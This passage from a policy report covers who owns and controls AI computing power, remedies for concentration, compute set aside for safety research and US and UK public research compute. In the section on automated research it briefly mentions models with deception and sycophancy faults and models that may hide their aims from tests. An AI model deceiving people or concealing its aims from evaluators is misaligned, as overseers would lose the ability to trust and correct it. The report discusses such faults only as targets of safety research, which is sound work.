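This situation may not last. Epoch AI offers a deliberately naive illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple what they have every year, while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

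share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

The share reaches 40% after about 2.4 years and 84% after five. Seven months later it would pass 100%, so the developers would have to slow down before then, or chip production would have to speed up. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining the fourfold growth beyond that point would require capital spending to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. If the five developers start with a combined 38%, the same growth rates bring them to 100% in 3.3 years.

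The illustration is very sensitive to small changes in growth. If the two companies grew 3.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, their share would take 4.5 years to double. Still, most of the evidence from 2026 points towards rapid growth. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute that year, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100e that xAI had built for itself, and part of a second data centre. Epoch AI reported that the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% by May, and thought these two developers were the most likely cause. After such a rise, a researcher with a fixed budget can buy nearly a quarter fewer hours.

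### Location and legal control

Governments can most easily inspect data centres, or order them to stop, on their own territory. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) therefore tried to map where AI chips are, using the websites of six large American and Chinese cloud providers. These providers group linked data centres into cloud regions, each named after a nearby city, and customers choose which region runs their work. In October 2023 the researchers recorded which Nvidia chips each of 187 regions offered.

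"Compute North vs. Compute South" found AI chips in 101 cloud regions across 30 countries, and sorted the world's countries into three groups. "Compute North" countries host chips suited to training. "Compute South" countries have only older chips, better suited to running finished models, and "Compute Desert" countries have no AI chips in the public cloud. In 2023, the 17 countries and territories in the North had Nvidia's A100 or a newer chip, while the 13 in the South had nothing better than the V100, launched in 2017. Only nine cloud regions offered the H100, then the best chip. Eight were in the United States and one was in the Netherlands.

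The labels do not always match a country's wealth. Switzerland had only V100s, and so did Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. Norway and Finland had cloud regions without any of the GPUs on the researchers' list.

In *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu repeated their census with nine providers that make up about 70% of the global market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* gives the main results. Of 225 cloud regions, 132 had AI chips. They were in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suited to training. The United States had 26 of the regions, China 22 and the European Union 27. Brazil was the only country in South America with AI chips, and South Africa the only one in Africa. The earlier census had also found AI chips in Argentina, Chile and Peru, so either the providers had retired old chips there or the researchers had changed what they counted.

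A major weakness of both censuses is that they count cloud regions rather than chips, so a region with a few hundred A100s counts as much as one with a hundred thousand. Cloud providers keep the quantities secret. None of the ten experts whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed would give a number, though they generally agreed that American regions probably held more chips of any given type. The OECD now collects similar data automatically and for smaller areas, but its data still don't show quantities, and it rates each area by the best chip on offer there. Counting from cloud providers' public listings also misses private clusters such as Colossus.

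Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, compiled a database of large AI clusters and found that the United States hosted about 75% of their combined performance. Companies owned 80% of the total performance in 2025, up from 40% in 2019, while the public sector's share fell below 20%. The database covered only an estimated 10 to 20% of the performance of the world's clusters, and Epoch AI has since stopped maintaining it. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, was still using the 75% figure in 2026 because there was no better one.

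A country that hosts a data centre may not be the only one with power over it. Under international law, a state can claim authority over its own companies when they act abroad. Both the United States and China have laws that oblige their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined how far such authority might reach. They used public information to record who operated each of 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, with a combined value of $360 billion.

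American companies ran 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by value, and 56% by value of those described as having AI uses. Chinese companies ran 5% by value. Operators from the host country ran only 11%, which is awkward for governments that built data centres at home in order to control them. Richardson and colleagues then combined their result with an outside estimate that 54% of the world's data centre capacity is in the United States:

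0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

By this calculation, the American government has some legal claim over about three-quarters of the world's computing capacity, but the estimate is uncertain. The researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the value, and if American companies run the same share of that as they do of the rest, the result rises to about 88%. The true figure could also be lower, because China publishes little about its data centres. The sample may be biased in either direction, because the researchers found projects by asking an AI search tool about each country's "sovereign compute" and its partnerships with large companies. Even a legal claim would not give Washington full control, since it would usually have to negotiate with the host country, which has its own claim to the same data centre.

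These different measures help explain why people often say that the United States and China hold 90% of the world's AI compute, even though Chinese companies own only about 5% of the chips.

| What the figure counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power by owner, end of 2025 | 71% (five hyperscalers only) | Just over 5% |
| Performance of known clusters by location, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% |
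| Cloud regions with AI chips by location, 2025 | 20% | 17% |
| Cloud regions with AI chips by operator, 2025 | 66% | 30% |

The 90% probably comes from adding the 75% and 15% of cluster performance that Epoch AI reported in 2025. The combined figure doesn't show how the two countries divide it. The ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) also gets above 90%, by counting operators. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* reports that American companies run 87 of the cloud regions in the second Oxford census and Chinese companies run 39, together 95% of the total. But the Chinese-run regions may contain far fewer and weaker chips than the American-run ones.

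China's 15% of cluster performance is harder to reconcile with its 5% of chips. Differences in coverage and timing explain the gap better than location, which can't account for much of it because Chinese companies probably keep most of their chips in China. The 15% describes a small and uneven sample from early 2025, while the 5% is an estimate for all leading AI chips sold by the end of that year, and China's share was falling. The 5% is therefore the better estimate of how much computing power Chinese companies own.

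### Remedies aimed at ownership

Competition authorities in most large economies can already block mergers. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) lists this as one way to keep the market for compute from becoming more concentrated, along with action against companies that charge unfair prices or favour their own services. In 2022 Nvidia gave up its purchase of the chip designer Arm after the US Federal Trade Commission sued to stop it. But the hyperscalers reached their 71% share mainly by buying chips and designing their own, which merger law does not prevent.

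Partnerships are also hard to regulate under merger rules. In 2024 and 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic did not qualify for investigation under its merger rules. A stricter option in the 2023 paper would ban cloud providers from making any investment in model developers. That would remove a conflict of interest, but it would also remove a large source of the money those developers use to rent chips.

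Cloud-switching rules are the remedy closest to taking full effect, at least in Europe. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing* estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold two-thirds of the $600 billion cloud market, and objects that customers can move data in for free but may pay thousands of dollars to take it out. The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires providers to let customers switch and, as adopted, bans switching charges from January 2027.

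This may help a good deal for ordinary business software, but for AI the exit fee is probably a minor obstacle. Code that engineers have tuned for Google's TPUs needs work before it runs well on Nvidia's chips, and large developers sign contracts for several years. When chips are scarce, the right to leave a provider is of little use unless another provider has spare chips.

Some American scholars want to regulate the cloud as a utility, like electricity or the telephone network. Ramzanali (2025) argues for rules based on lessons from other sectors, and *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* makes the legal case that an oligopoly controls the technologies other AI businesses depend on. Under such rules, a provider would keep its chips but might have to serve all customers on equal terms, publish its prices and stop favouring its own AI laboratory. In the United States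 this remains a proposal. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) draws on the Telecommunications Act of 1996, written when Congress worried that established companies would use their control of essential facilities to keep competitors out. It recommends regulating how owners behave, because the technology changes too fast for detailed technical rules.

A duty to serve everyone equally could protect a safety researcher from losing an account for publishing embarrassing results. But it would not make computing cheaper, and in a shortage the regulator would still have to decide who gets access first.

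Quotas would limit ownership directly, as the US cap on radio spectrum did. From the mid-1990s until 2003, the Federal Communications Commission limited how much of the spectrum for mobile phones one company could hold in any area. It later moved to judging deals case by case. A cap of 20% of the world's AI computing power per company would now affect only Google, which would have to give up about 1 million H100e.

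The comparison with radio has serious weaknesses. Governments license spectrum, so they can easily refuse to give one company more, but nobody needs a licence just to own a chip. The amount of usable spectrum is also nearly fixed, while the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. A cap on the number of chips a company owns would be out of date within months. A cap on its percentage of the world total would require regulators to know that total, and Epoch AI's estimate is uncertain by several million H100e. If the biggest buyers had to stop buying, manufacturers might also make fewer chips instead of selling them to someone else.

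No country caps ownership of AI chips in this way, and the nearest proposals have other aims. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) suggests limits and tradable allowances to reward efficient computing. It concedes that government oversight could slow growth and that critics see unrestricted AI development as a matter of national security. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) considers caps as low as five H100s per owner to keep dangerous systems from being built. It finds that such caps alone would be unlikely to dramatically slow the discovery of better algorithms. To enforce them, governments would need a central register of chips and a way to verify where each one is, and an ownership quota would need at least the register.

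According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *European AI Sovereignty Meets the Silicon Shortage* (2026), 25 chief executives of European cloud companies called in March 2026 for the EU's planned cloud and AI law to include ownership and "effective control" requirements like those of the European Defence Fund. Such rules, based on nationality, would change which companies could compete for some European business and could leave customers with fewer chips to choose from.

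The main argument against all these remedies is that large owners can provide computing more cheaply. In *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, written for the Bank for International Settlements, Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026) explain that AI needs huge upfront investment, and that the cost per unit then falls as a company grows. Companies can save more by combining several stages of production. In the early 2000s, the large American AI companies in their sample worked in about two of the industry's five layers, which range from chips to finished applications. They now work in three or four.

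Integration can lower the cost of computing. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm that Epoch AI cites, estimates that an hour on Google's newest TPU costs 44% less to provide than an hour on a comparable Nvidia chip. A small company could not afford to develop such a chip, and forcing Google to split up its business might lose some of the saving. But if Google keeps the saving for its own laboratory, integration gives it an advantage over every developer that has to rent chips, and customers get little of the benefit.

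Frost and colleagues do not think the industry's present structure is necessarily harmful. They describe fierce competition among the largest companies, but cite research in which similar industries begin with companies competing for the market and end with only a few left. Control over scarce inputs may then keep new companies out. They admit that it is hard to tell how close the industry is to the best level of competition. They favour fair access to computing power and data, common technical standards and stronger competition policy over breaking up the largest companies.

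There is also a safety argument for leaving ownership concentrated, because inspectors can track five large owners more easily than five hundred small ones. This is part of why Sastry and colleagues think compute is practical to govern. Splitting up the fleets would also do little by itself for outside researchers. If a cap forced Google to sell a million H100e, the most likely buyers would be companies such as Anthropic, which was ready to pay billions of dollars a year for Colossus. A university or small safety group could not match that price and would get a share only if somebody set it aside.

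## Computing power set aside for safety research

The most direct way to give safety researchers computing power is to reserve some for them. A company can set aside some of its chips for its safety teams, and a funder can pay for computing time that researchers elsewhere could not afford.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. The company promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the work.

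In May 2024, ten months after the team was formed, Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for GPUs. Anonymous accounts of a falling-out deserve some caution, but these are similar to Leike's public complaint.

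Outsiders would have found it hard to prove that OpenAI broke the pledge, because the company had not said how to count the 20%. Fortune pointed out that it could mean 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. The table below compares these readings, with 100 units representing a year's use of all the compute OpenAI had in 2023. It assumes that the company's compute then triples every year, roughly the growth OpenAI reported from 2023 to 2025.

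| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 compute, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 20% of one year's compute, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| The same amount, mostly at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |
| 20% of all compute as it grows | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 800 |

The last row is a misreading, since the pledge covered only compute secured by July 2023, but it shows how much the words "to date" matter. Under the most generous correct reading, the team would have 20 of the company's 2,700 units in the fourth year, or 0.7%. "Secured" is also vague, because it might include chips that a company has ordered but not yet received.

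### Deciding what counts as safety

An exact number of chip-hours is of little use unless people agree on what counts as safety work. Safety researchers did much to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The method also helped turn raw language models into products that millions of people wanted to use, so a company could count work on it as safety research, capability research, or both.

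In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. The figure matches the 2023 pledge, but that compute was meant for the Superalignment team to discover methods for future systems, while monitoring looks for problems in existing ones. A company that counted both as "safety compute" could report a large share while doing very little research.

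Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to make such figures checkable. A company would log each job's GPU-hours, who ran it, and the chips and code or data it used. AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the jobs, and the company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects not classed as capability research. An outside auditor would check the result. Any job that improves capabilities would count as capability research, even if it also improves safety. Dean and Larsen admit that they cannot precisely define the boundary between capability research and other work.

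The strict rule removes an easy way to cheat, but it also undercounts safety research. A project that helps safety a great deal but also advances capabilities slightly would add nothing to the safety total, so a company judged only by that total would have a reason to avoid such projects.

### What companies disclose, and the one-third proposal

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. The share was 12% for research that AI carried out. When work advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, so it called the figures conservative.

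This is much more informative than the statement by Anthropic's chief executive days earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that the company had always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks (Amodei, 2026). Still, the 6% covers a single week, and Anthropic did the classifying itself. Anthropic promises in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that outside evaluators will monitor such figures. Dean and Larsen think a thorough audit could limit errors to about 6% if a company were trying to cheat. If they mean six percentage points, the error could be as large as the entire safety share Anthropic reported.

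In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% is less than a fifth of that, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the proposal concerns money, which also pays for staff, and covers ethics as well as safety. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's caveat that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on compute.

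That caveat probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Suppose compute makes up half of a company's research budget, and safety gets 6% of that compute. For safety to reach a third of the whole budget, it would also need 61% of the other research spending, including salaries. If compute makes up 70% of the budget, safety would need 97% of the rest.

Another way to estimate a company's effort is to count what it publishes. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by title. The safety share rose at OpenAI and fell at Anthropic. But this method counts a product post the same as a year-long research project, and the companies have different standards for what they post. The drop at Anthropic may only mean that its product teams now write more. Publication counts are a poor substitute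 for compute figures, though anyone can check them without the company's help.

Giving safety research a larger share of a company's computing power leaves less for other uses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a company that divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. In the model, moving an hour of compute to safety research directly increases safety by the same amount whether it comes from customers or from capability research. Taking it from capability research also gives safety knowledge more time to develop before each new capability arrives, but customers wait longer for better models.

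In Gan's main scenario, a company that shifted compute from its customers to safety research early cut the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%. When the starting chance was 25%, the same shift cut it to 14%. Also cutting capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point. These percentages are not forecasts, because the starting risks are assumptions and nobody has measured how much an hour of computing improves safety. A more useful result for anyone writing a pledge is that fixing a constant safety share in advance has little downside, even before researchers know which methods will work. The exception is when safety work also speeds up capabilities, so the definition of safety matters here too.

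### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

A company can also set aside time for safety research by delaying training. On 30 November 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI companies needed to slow down, though he still thought a full stop was infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January for its next model. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no security incident prompted the delay, which Amodei said he would extend if safety progress was not good enough by January.

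Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models and will wait 14 days before using newly trained models to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* that the company is moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, on top of dozens it had already moved.

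During the two-week waiting period, Anthropic's researchers may use the newest model for alignment, security and safety work, but not to build a more capable successor. This is similar to setting aside chips for safety teams, though none of these measures guarantees them a fixed number.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how much the measures would slow AI down. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, so staff can keep improving the algorithms and data for the big training run while it is delayed.

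The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the same model. If Anthropic maintained it throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, on the generous assumption that the rule applied from January 2027 to every small improvement in an AI model. All these figures are medians of wide ranges.

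Lifland's group wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, so it judges the measures by how much delay they cause. Anthropic, however, said the purpose of the delay was to improve security and alignment. By that standard, what the reassigned staff achieve matters more than the two or three days of delay.

Outsiders will have trouble judging either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company decides for itself which work counts as safety during the 14 days. The critic found some better evidence in the prospectus Anthropic filed in October before going public, in which the company had already told investors that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, the critic accepts that some delay took place. Dean and Larsen want companies to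 publish their compute shares in financial disclosures for much the same reason.

Evaluators who work inside the company could check more. Amodei has promised them roughly the same access as employees, but Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies do not yet fully provide it, partly to protect their intellectual property.

### The Alignment Project

Researchers outside AI companies need someone else to set compute aside for them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, launched a fund that does this in July 2025. The government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives the fund's starting budget as more than £15 million. The fund offered grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon Web Services, and venture capital for companies working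 on alignment.

The Alignment Project's budget grew as more backers joined. In its first round, the project awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Its backers include the British, Canadian and Australian governments and several charities, as well as OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS and Anthropic.

Researchers from any discipline, from computer science to cognitive science, can apply for support. The expert advisers who guide the fund's research focus include Bengio, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research group Redwood Research. Besides money, a project can get cloud credits, credits for using companies' models, and regular advice from one of the institute's alignment researchers. Few other schemes that hand out computing time are devoted entirely to safety.

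The credits would make a real difference to a university group. Split evenly among 60 projects, £5 million is about £83,000 each. That buys roughly 60,000 GPU-hours at the five-year reserved price Khandelwal and colleagues found on Amazon, which was under $2 an hour for an A100. On their timings, this is enough to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model eight times or a 6.9-billion-parameter model three times. A group with four A100s of its own would need more than a year and a half to do the same work. The even split is only illustrative, since a theorist may need no chips. Short-term rentals also cost more than five-year ones, so the same money would buy fewer hours.

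The sums are still small compared with what an AI company can spend on its own safety teams. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Even if only a tenth of that paid for research, a 6% safety share would come to about $54 million in six months, roughly eight times the full value of the AWS credits.

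The fund made its first grants in 2025, and alignment research can take years, so it is too early to judge the fund by its findings. Researchers can't yet plan around it, either. Applications are closed, and the institute considered a similar programme unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. A group that hires an engineer to run large experiments needs to know whether it will still have chips for that engineer in two years.

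### Turning compute into research with AI agents

When Gelles and colleagues surveyed AI researchers, most considered skilled people more important than compute. That could change if AI agents can do safety research themselves, because a funder could then get more research by buying chip-hours.

Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues tested part of this idea at Anthropic in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They had AI agents work as alignment researchers on small open models with ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten faults, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

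This is strong evidence that agents can do useful safety work, at least on problems with a clear score. When a fault is measurable, an agent can change the model, check whether the score improves and try again, so more compute allows more attempts. Using small models reduces the compute needed for each attempt. The same conditions limit what the result shows about harder problems. The best of many attempts may have scored highest partly because of luck or a quirk of the test, and a fix that works on a small model may fail on a much larger one. Someone also had to identify the ten faults and find ways to measure them before the agents could start.

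Choosing what to work on seems much harder for AI. Baig, Joren and Benton tested this in August 2026 with TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of safety research proposals. A model picks the better proposal in each pair, and the researchers compare its choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on that 60% is about ten percentage points either way, so the best model may have done little better than guessing.

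Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November. Two scored near chance, and a third, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below chance. TASTE is small, and its labels record experts' opinions about proposals, which may differ from how the projects would turn out. Still, these results show no sign that judgement improves automatically as models get better at other things.

Weak judgement limits how much research extra compute can buy. Suppose people must spend a share j of a project's time on judgement, and agents do the remaining work s times faster than people would:

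speed-up = 1 ÷ (j + (1 − j) ÷ s)

If human judgement takes a fifth of a project's time and agents do everything else ten times faster, the project finishes 3.6 times faster. However many chips the funder adds, the speed-up cannot exceed five times. Letting the agents judge as well would remove this limit, but they would pick many of the wrong projects.

A funder with spare chip-hours would therefore do best to give agents problems that people have already defined and can score. For less settled questions, such as whether a model hides its aims in ways nobody has thought to test, paying experienced researchers may still improve safety more than spending the same money on chips.

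### When the companies under study supply the credits

OpenAI and Anthropic help pay for the Alignment Project, and its researchers may study the companies' models. AWS supplies cloud credits, and its parent company, Amazon, has invested in Anthropic. One of the project's advisers, Sydney Levine, works at Google DeepMind. A researcher who hopes for more credits next year has a reason to avoid embarrassing the company that provides them, even without being asked to.

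The best evidence on how company credits affect research comes from science in general. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) examined 104,226 papers from 2018 to 2025 that cite AI models, and recorded who funded them. After adjusting for field, year and other sources of funding, it found that papers with industry credits were 3.8 percentage points less likely to use an open-weight model and 4.1 points more likely to depend on a model available only through a company's interface. The credits were not associated with using or building on AI models more often.

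By contrast, papers supported by donated hardware or supercomputer time were 1.1 points more likely to use open-weight models, and also more likely to build on the models they used. Trišović and Sivaloganathan suggest this is because researchers can run any model on a donated GPU but can spend credits only on one company's platform.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Only 940 of the papers acknowledged credits, and some of the link is automatic, since people with OpenAI credits will naturally use OpenAI's closed models. Adjusting for model size removes about half of the difference. Among the 61,689 papers whose authors' countries are known, the difference shrinks to 1.1 points and is no longer statistically significant. Researchers who already wanted a closed model may also be more likely to apply for credits. The study does not claim that credits caused the choice, and it discloses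 that its authors received OpenAI credits.

Using closed models for safety research isn't necessarily a sign of bias, because someone has to test the products that millions of people use, and free credits make that affordable. A greater worry is that researchers who receive credits might choose gentler tests or keep quiet about bad results. Trišović and Sivaloganathan did not study whether this happens.

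Pooling the money, as the Alignment Project does, should help. A researcher who gets a grant from a fund with more than a dozen backers owes less to any one of them than a researcher who gets credits directly from OpenAI owes to OpenAI. The AI Security Institute, which leads the fund, has no models to sell. But it advertises its priority access to the leading companies' models, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

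AWS credits leave researchers freer than credits for a single developer's models would, because researchers can use them to run open-weight models. Trišović and Sivaloganathan recommend that public funders combine company credits with access to open-weight models, or give researchers computing time that they can use for any model. They also want universities to make researchers declare free computing as they already declare other conflicts of interest. For safety research, funders could add a rule that no supplier may see results early or withdraw credits because of them, so that testers could criticise a company's models without losing the computing they need for other work.

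## Public research computing in the United States and the United Kingdom

Governments can also provide computing power to researchers who apply for it, which is usually called public compute. The United States and the United Kingdom both run large public compute programmes. The American programme mostly allocates machines and credits that other organisations contribute, many of them companies, while the British government pays for its own supercomputers.

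### The American pilot

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds academic research, launched the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024 as a two-year pilot. It combines time on federal supercomputers with cloud credits, datasets and trained models from outside partners. These partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft (GovExec, 2026), and NSF counts more than 25 from the private sector. By September 2026 the pilot had supported over 800 research projects. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) gives a figure of about 900, but this counts research teams and educators rather than projects.

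Researchers can apply to the NAIRR every month. According to Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), a guide from a company that sells grant-writing software, they submit a form and a three-page request by the 15th and get a decision by the end of the following month. A start-up allocation lasts about three months and a full one about a year. Researchers at American universities, nonprofits and government agencies may apply, as may small companies that already hold federal grants. Graduate students can apply with a letter of support from an adviser. Because reviewers decide month by month, they don't have to rank a whole year's applicants against each other.

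In return, researchers must publish their results and make what they produce publicly available. This suits most academic work, but it could be awkward for a safety team that finds a way to disable a popular model's safeguards and wants to keep the details private.

Allocations vary widely. Nvidia's contribution gives a project at least four of its DGX machines for a month or more, which is at least about 23,000 GPU-hours at eight GPUs per machine. A few teams can get time on thousands of GB200 GPUs at NSF's largest computing facility. Granted puts the pilot's total capacity at 3.77 exaflops, or 3.77 × 10^18 operations per second, but doesn't give their precision. That would equal about 1,900 H100s if these are 8-bit operations, or about 3,800 if they are 16-bit, which an H100 performs half as fast.

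Research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI was among the NAIRR pilot's first priorities in 2024, and one of the programme's four current goals is to advance "AI interpretability, security and trust". (Interpretability research tries to work out how a model arrives at its outputs.) But the goal reserves no GPU-hours for this work, and the published totals of 800 projects and 900 teams do not show how many studied safety.

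Relying on donations has drawbacks, because the donor chooses what to give and for how long, and public money may then go towards making the gift usable. NSF paid the San Diego Supercomputer Center to support NAIRR researchers working on Nvidia's cloud platform, as UC San Diego's *San Diego Supercomputer Center Receives NSF Grant to Enable AI Research* describes. Trišović and Sivaloganathan found that papers with company credits depend more often on closed models, while papers with donated hardware lean towards open ones. This also applies to NAIRR, which hands out both credits and donated hardware.

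The companies' involvement helps some safety research, though. A team that wants to test OpenAI's closed models may benefit more from OpenAI's participation in NAIRR than from extra GPUs.

### What the new American money buys

The pilot was due to end in January 2026. NSF requested proposals to run a successor only four months before that, in *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), and full proposals were not due until February. The pilot continued past its planned end. On 1 September 2026, NSF announced a five-year, $35 million award for an operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead together with the Texas Advanced Computing Center.

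This pays for a single national website for applications, technical support, training and coordination between the partners, not for chips. At the pilot's rate of about 360 teams a year, it comes to roughly $19,000 per team. Granted argues that this is the right way to spend the money, because the main obstacle for researchers at smaller universities was having nowhere obvious to apply and nobody to ask when a job failed. It gives no figures to support this, but the claim is consistent with the survey by Gelles and colleagues, in which researchers valued skilled people above computing power.

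NSF's regional hubs programme works in a similar way. It offers about $100 million through around ten awards of $4 million to $12 million over five years, with no more than one for each state or region. The money pays for coordination and training, and the universities and other members of each hub must provide their own computing power. NSF is spending up to $135 million on the two schemes, and both rely on others to supply the chips.

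NSF expects to award 1,500 graduate research fellowships in the 2027 financial year, down from nearly 2,600, according to Granted. American universities may therefore have fewer students to use GPUs, even if support for using them improves.

NAIRR is not yet permanent in law, despite Granted's headline. Senators from both parties reintroduced a bill in 2026 that would formally establish it, according to MeriTalk. If the bill has not passed when a new Congress begins in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again. A five-year agreement still lets researchers plan further ahead than the pilot did, although NSF's budget depends on Congress every year.

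The operations centre's deputy director says it is specifically aligned with the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. Genesis has considerable computing power of its own. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* describes a machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with more than 4,000 AMD chips and a peak 8-bit speed equal to that of about 10,000 H100s. Genesis gets half the machine's time, about 14 million GPU-hours a year. AMD names three Genesis projects as users, which work on fusion power plants, new materials and river forecasting.

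National Compute has also reportedly donated $100 million in computing credits to the mission. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would buy 50 million GPU-hours, enough to run about 5,700 chips for a year. Donated credits are often worth less than their stated value, because donors count them at list price and large customers pay less. If NAIRR follows Genesis's priorities, safety researchers will have to compete for NAIRR's resources with well-supported scientific projects.

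### Britain's two supercomputers

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) began with a £250 million programme and two machines. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* lists 1,024 Intel GPUs in Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, and 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips in Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol. A GH200 combines a CPU with a GPU that has the same peak 8-bit speed as the H100 and is of the same generation, so Isambard-AI amounts to roughly 5,448 H100 equivalents (H100e).

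Isambard-AI is large for a university system but very small by the standards of a frontier developer. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, 320 times Isambard-AI's capacity. If Isambard-AI ran without a break for a year, it would deliver 47.7 million GPU-hours, which OpenAI's chips could deliver in about 27 hours.

The UK government plans to make AIRR twenty times larger by 2030, and its *UK Compute Roadmap* commits more than £1 billion to this. Part of the growth has already come from Cambridge. A £36 million upgrade with AMD chips was meant to raise capacity there sixfold by spring 2026, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* (2026). The UK government's *AI Research Resource* now lists the Cambridge machine Zenith in place of Dawn. A much larger machine,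 costing £750 million, should join AIRR in 2030, according to the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*.

In January 2025, the UK government set a target of expanding the AI Research Resource (AIRR) twentyfold by 2030, which requires growth of about 82% a year. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so AIRR could meet its target and still have a smaller share of the total. Twenty supercomputers the size of Isambard-AI would have the computing power of about 109,000 H100 chips, or 6% of what OpenAI already had in 2025.

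An evidence annex from the UK government projected that public-sector demand for computing could reach twenty times the combined capacity of Isambard-AI and Dawn by 2030. The plan would roughly meet that projected demand, though it was never intended to match OpenAI.

### How applicants get time on AIRR

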